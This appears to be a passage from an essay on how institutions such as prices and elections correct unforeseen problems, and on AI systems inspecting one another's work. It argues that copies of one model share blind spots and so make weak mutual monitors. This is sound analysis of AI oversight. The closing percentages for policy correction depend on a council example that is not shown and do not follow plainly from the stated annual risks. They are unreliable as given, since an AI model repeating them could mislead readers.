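No single person understands how a large city gets its food. Farmers, drivers, bankers and health inspectors each understand a part of it, and they use prices to decide what to do more or less of. If a shopper stops buying pears, fewer pears arrive, though she knows nothing about orchards or shipping. Similarly, voters cannot predict the effects of a budget, but they can notice when their lives get worse and vote for somebody else.

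These arrangements rely on correcting problems as they appear rather than foreseeing them, so they answer much of the argument about unforeseeable responses. Jedlička cites *War and Technology* (2016), in which Roland compares an invention to an open door. People decide whether to open the door and then whether to walk through it. Neither decision requires them to understand everything on the other side.

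AI could also make institutions work better. It could explain a tax law to everyone it affects, compare what a minister promised with what she did, or find a contract clause that a lawyer missed. Rival AI systems could check each other's work for mistakes, as opposing experts do in court.

Today's institutions depend on people at every level. For each part of the food supply, there is someone who understands it and who also needs the food. If AI systems did all the specialised work, other AI systems would have to do most of the inspecting. Whether that is safe depends on how different the systems are from one another. Three inspectors that each miss one fault in ten will all miss the same fault only once in a thousand cases if their mistakes are unrelated, but once in ten if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots.

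Institutions also take time to correct mistakes. Suppose voters can change a policy every four years. In the council example, if the risk of an unforeseen response is 10% a year, the policy has an 83% chance of being on course at the next election. If the risk is 50% a year, that chance falls to 53%, only slightly better than chance alone. Voting every year would raise the 53% to 75%, but it would help only if voters could tell within a year that something had gone wrong.
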